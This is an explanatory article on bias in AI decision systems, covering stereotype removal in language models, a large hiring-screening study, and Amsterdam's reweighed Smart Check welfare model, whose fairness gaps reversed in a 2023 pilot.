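Keita and colleagues then tested the cues separately in a smaller experiment with four models. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role.

Removing a gender direction might not stop a model from favoring "decisive" people. An employer may want someone decisive, so it isn't obvious that this preference should be removed. But Keita and colleagues cite research showing that recommendation letters describe women in warmer and less assertive terms than men. A model that favors assertive words would then set lower pay for women because of how other people describe them.

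### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

A translation system may need to recognise that a name is Vietnamese, and a model with no information about ethnicity would do this badly. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes but keep such knowledge. They had Gemma-2-9B match names to races and genders to test its knowledge, and match 41 professions to races and genders to test for stereotypes. They measured bias as how far its answers about professions were from naming each group equally often.

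The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find what to remove. This is a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They switched off the 100 features per layer that either most influenced the model's answers or correlated most strongly with a group.

Switching off the most influential features for race and names reduced racial bias by 34.2% and accuracy at recognising names by race by only 2.1%. The equivalent edit for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly improved recognition. But switching off the features that correlated with race in the profession task reduced name accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced bias. For the education that each profession requires, removing influential features increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession.

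Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition have independent mechanisms, but elsewhere they call racial bias "deeply entangled" with recognition. Their results fit the weaker claim that some edits can partly separate the two. Even the best edit for race left about two-thirds of the bias, and the experiments covered one family of models. The MMLU scores in the hiring study don't resolve the question either, because a general knowledge test could easily miss a loss of recognition.

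An employer can avoid much of the problem by applying the edit only when the model screens résumés. But the edit can still damage the screening if the attribute is associated with what the employer wants to know. In a study by He and colleagues, 88% of chest X-rays with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Using LEACE to erase information about the tube lowered a linear classifier's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. LEACE had equalised the averages for images with and without a tube, which also removed much of the difference between sick and healthy lungs.

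Equalising the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung reduced the damage and kept the AUC at 0.865. An employer could similarly equalise the averages between equally qualified men and women. But it would need a trustworthy label for "qualified", so it would face the same problem as the hospital in choosing what to predict.

### Four million real applications

Tests with edited résumés can't show what happens to real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, all screened by a single vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and risk-taking, and a separate classifier for each role compared their play with that of people already in the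 job. The vendor's models did not read names or résumés, and the study did not test activation editing.

Bommasani and colleagues used a version of the American "four-fifths rule" in which a position has adverse impact on a group when the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the vendor passed, recommending 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

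Pooling results across jobs can hide large gaps between groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a finance job, and the software recommends 30 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White applicants. For a warehouse job with the same numbers of applicants, it recommends 80 Black and 50 White applicants. Overall, it recommends 110 of 200 applicants in each group, even though its recommendations for the finance job fail the rule badly.

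When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper, 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,000 more applications would have advanced. The true numbers are probably larger, since about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

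The vendor had aimed to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why gaps remained, but a model can pass a bias test on a vendor's test data and still fail it on the applicants for a particular job.

An edited language model could fail the four-fifths rule too, even if changing the name on a résumé never changed its decision. The rule compares selection rates between real groups, whose résumés differ. If Black applicants have had fewer chances to do internships and the model rewards internships, they will get fewer interviews whether or not the model represents race. An employer that edits its model therefore still has to count how many people from each group the model recommends for each job.

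When many employers use one vendor, they may also reject the same people. About 4% of those who applied to ten positions received no recommendations, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well these people would have done the jobs, so some of the rejections may have been right. But if an edit changes acceptance rates for reasons unrelated to race, as it seems to have done in Gemma-3 12B, it will do so for every employer that uses the edited model.

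## Amsterdam's welfare model: a debiased system in a live pilot

A remedy for bias can work in tests and still fail on real applicants, as it did with Smart Check, a model Amsterdam used to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The first version wrongly flagged too many migrants. The city reweighed the training data to correct this, and the new version passed its tests. In a live pilot in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women more often than men, the reverse of the original gaps. The city cancelled the project.

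Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and had the city run tests on data the city could not legally share. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, adds interviews with people who built the model and people who opposed it.

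### How Smart Check scored applications

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or their children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening and send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which would contain errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since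 anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. In simplified form, the risk score s comes from

log(s / (1 − s)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where b is a constant and each f converts one feature into points. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, had raised or lowered the score. The 15 features also included earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with obvious stand-ins such as postcode. But a readable curve doesn't reveal whether a feature is standing in for nationality. If migrants move house more often, points for extra addresses will fall mainly on them.

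Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for further investigation. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy". The label was a proxy, like cost in the hospital score, and the city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement. The training data was also very unrepresentative of the people the model would screen. More than half of the training cases had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

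### Spreading wrongful investigations evenly

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so no group should face them at a higher rate than another. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was about the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

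The choice of the false positive share follows the advice in *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), which distinguishes punitive models from assistive ones. A punitive model harms people it flags by mistake, so its designers should compare false positives. An assistive model, such as one that allocates subsidies, does harm when it misses someone who needs help. The handbook also notes that the false positive share is more practical to calculate, because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of each group. The false positive rate requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound, which is normally unknown because nobody investigates them.

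In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The table gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures above them.

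| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (investigation-worthy) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes, so the model was biased against the Dutch when judged by the false discovery rate.

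The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

Groups with equal false positive shares can still face unequal risks. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. In the table, 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had sound applications, compared with 53% of the Dutch. Among people with sound applications, the chance of a wrongful flag would then be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants.

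### Reweighing the past cases

To correct the model, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. The handbook credits this technique, reweighing, to Kamiran and Calders (2012). In its standard form, each case gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of cases that would have this group and label if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. These invented counts are for a city with 1,000 past investigations.

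| Nationality and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
| Western, not worthy | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |

For the first row, the weight is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. Before weighting, 42% of the Western cases and 63% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals nationality no longer helps the model predict it.

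Amsterdam changed its weights in the same four directions as the table, though it may not have used this exact formula. It corrected only for Western and non-Western nationality. Reweighing doesn't directly equalise false positive shares, so the city had to retrain the model and measure those shares again. The gap in shares between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared, and the Dutch and non-Dutch shares were equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

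After reweighing, the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men. It had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighing widened that gap. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis had not looked at parenthood. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. This kind of conflict between fairness measures has a mathematical explanation.

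### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p are investigation-worthy. If the true positive rate is TPR, the model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. Let PPV be the precision, the share of flags that are correct, which equals 1 minus the false discovery rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is

FP = TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV

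Dividing this by the (1 − p) × N people with sound applications gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The first test's figures fit the identity:

- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so at least one of the other three quantities must differ too. Suppose a city forced the model to have a true positive rate of 52% and a false positive rate of 35% in both groups. With the base rates in the table, the false discovery rate would be 43% for the Dutch and 31% for the non-Dutch, a gap of 12 points, about twice the original one.

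*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) contains the identity. The paper studies COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both statements were true, and Chouldechova showed that because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a score with equal precision for both groups must have unequal error rates.

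Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

1. Among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive cases.
2. Positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
3. Negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

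A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those conditions is nearly true.

The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but all the gaps can shrink together if the model gets better at telling applications apart. This is a weaker limit than Lighthouse Reports suggests when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The table compares Smart Check's first test with an invented better model, keeping the base rates at 47% and 60%. For every 100 people in each group, the better model correctly flags 30 Dutch and 40 non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flags 10 and 11.

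| | First test, Dutch | First test, non-Dutch | Gap | Better model, Dutch | Better model, non-Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 18.5 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 11.0 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 18.0 | 18.9% | 27.5% | 8.6 |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 6.3 | 25.0% | 21.6% | 3.4 |

The journalists' description fits better when designers only move flags from one group to another. Raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants would lower their false positive rate. But it would remove the flags with the lowest risk scores first, so their false discovery rate, already lower than that of Dutch applicants, would usually fall further.

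The theorems also apply to whatever labels are used, accurate or not. If caseworkers were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the true base rates may be closer together than 47% and 60%, which would make the conflict smaller.

### The pilot

The city used the reweighed model on real applications for a few months in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July.) The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

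The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding the ones that deserved investigation.

### Why did the gaps reverse?

The threshold probably explains many of the excess flags. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation gives scores that are too high when few real cases do. Suppose 7% of incoming applications deserved investigation and nothing else differed from the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds of 0.07 / 0.93 gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed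 a threshold of about 0.94.

Setting a higher threshold would have been easy, but it might not have removed the gaps. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain than the excess of flags. The threshold could have contributed to the reversal if many Dutch applicants with sound applications scored just above 0.56 and few scored much higher.

A fall in the base rate can't by itself explain the reversal in the pilot, where the false positive share was higher for Dutch applicants, because it would push the gap the other way. At the base rates in the first test, equal false positive shares mean that the model is 1.3 times as likely to flag a sound application from a non-Dutch person as one from a Dutch person. If nearly everybody in both groups had a sound application, the false positive share would also be about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

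The applicants may have changed in other ways. The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, during the pandemic, and the pilot came more than a year later. The city had warned in its handbook that old data can lose predictive value, using the pandemic as an example.

Selective training data could explain the first model's bias. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 70 in each group deserve investigation. Caseworkers investigate 100 of the Dutch applicants and find 47 such cases, but they investigate only 80 of the non-Dutch applicants and find 48. The base rates in the records are then 47% and 60%, although the true rate is 7% in both groups, and a model trained on these records will rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier. The example also fits the finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often (53 against 32 here). But if selective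 data were the cause, reweighing should have helped, because it would have removed a difference that existed only in the records. Selective data therefore explains the original gap better than the reversal.

Reweighing may have overcorrected for nationality if the link between nationality and the label was weaker among the pilot's applicants than in the old investigations. The reversal for gender is harder to attribute to reweighing, because the city did not reweigh by gender. Reweighing by nationality could still have affected gender indirectly, since it widened the gap for parents.

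Chance is another possible explanation, particularly for gender. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is quite likely to occur by chance. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men and 36.6% of women, the difference would be 2.8 standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation.

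Finally, the staff who checked the flags may have introduced a gap. A flag counted as wrong when they decided the application didn't deserve investigation. If they were more lenient towards women and Dutch applicants, the model would appear to flag those groups wrongly more often, even if it was equally accurate for everyone.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and the new figures for the reweighed model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

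### Officials, critics and welfare recipients

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 paid to the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

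Stopping the pilot returned the decisions to caseworkers, whose flags the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the city was still choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The complaint is reasonable as it applies to the gaps between groups, but the model flagged more people without being clearly better at finding errors, so the pilot gave the city little other reason to prefer it.

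Some critics opposed the project regardless of its error rates. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, mentions the council's "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but not its main conclusion that the experiment should stop.

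Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a more general version of the council's argument. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if it had shown no racial disparity, and points to objections that would remain, such as the difficulty of challenging a score. He also criticizes companies for advertising bias audits of hiring tools without showing that the tools work. Amsterdam did better on that point, because it tested whether Smart Check was useful as well as fair.

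Surveys in other countries suggest that the council's distrust is common among benefit recipients. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from an AI that wrongly rejected more people. Recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right to appeal to a human made little difference. The surveys asked about AI that decides claims, which is more than Smart Check did.

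Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that reweighing for one attribute could leave bias against combinations of groups, such as migrant women. He thinks the city was solving the wrong problem, and suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a model would be assistive, so the city's handbook would require its designers to compare how many eligible people it missed in each group. It would also need different training data, because past investigations cover only people who applied.
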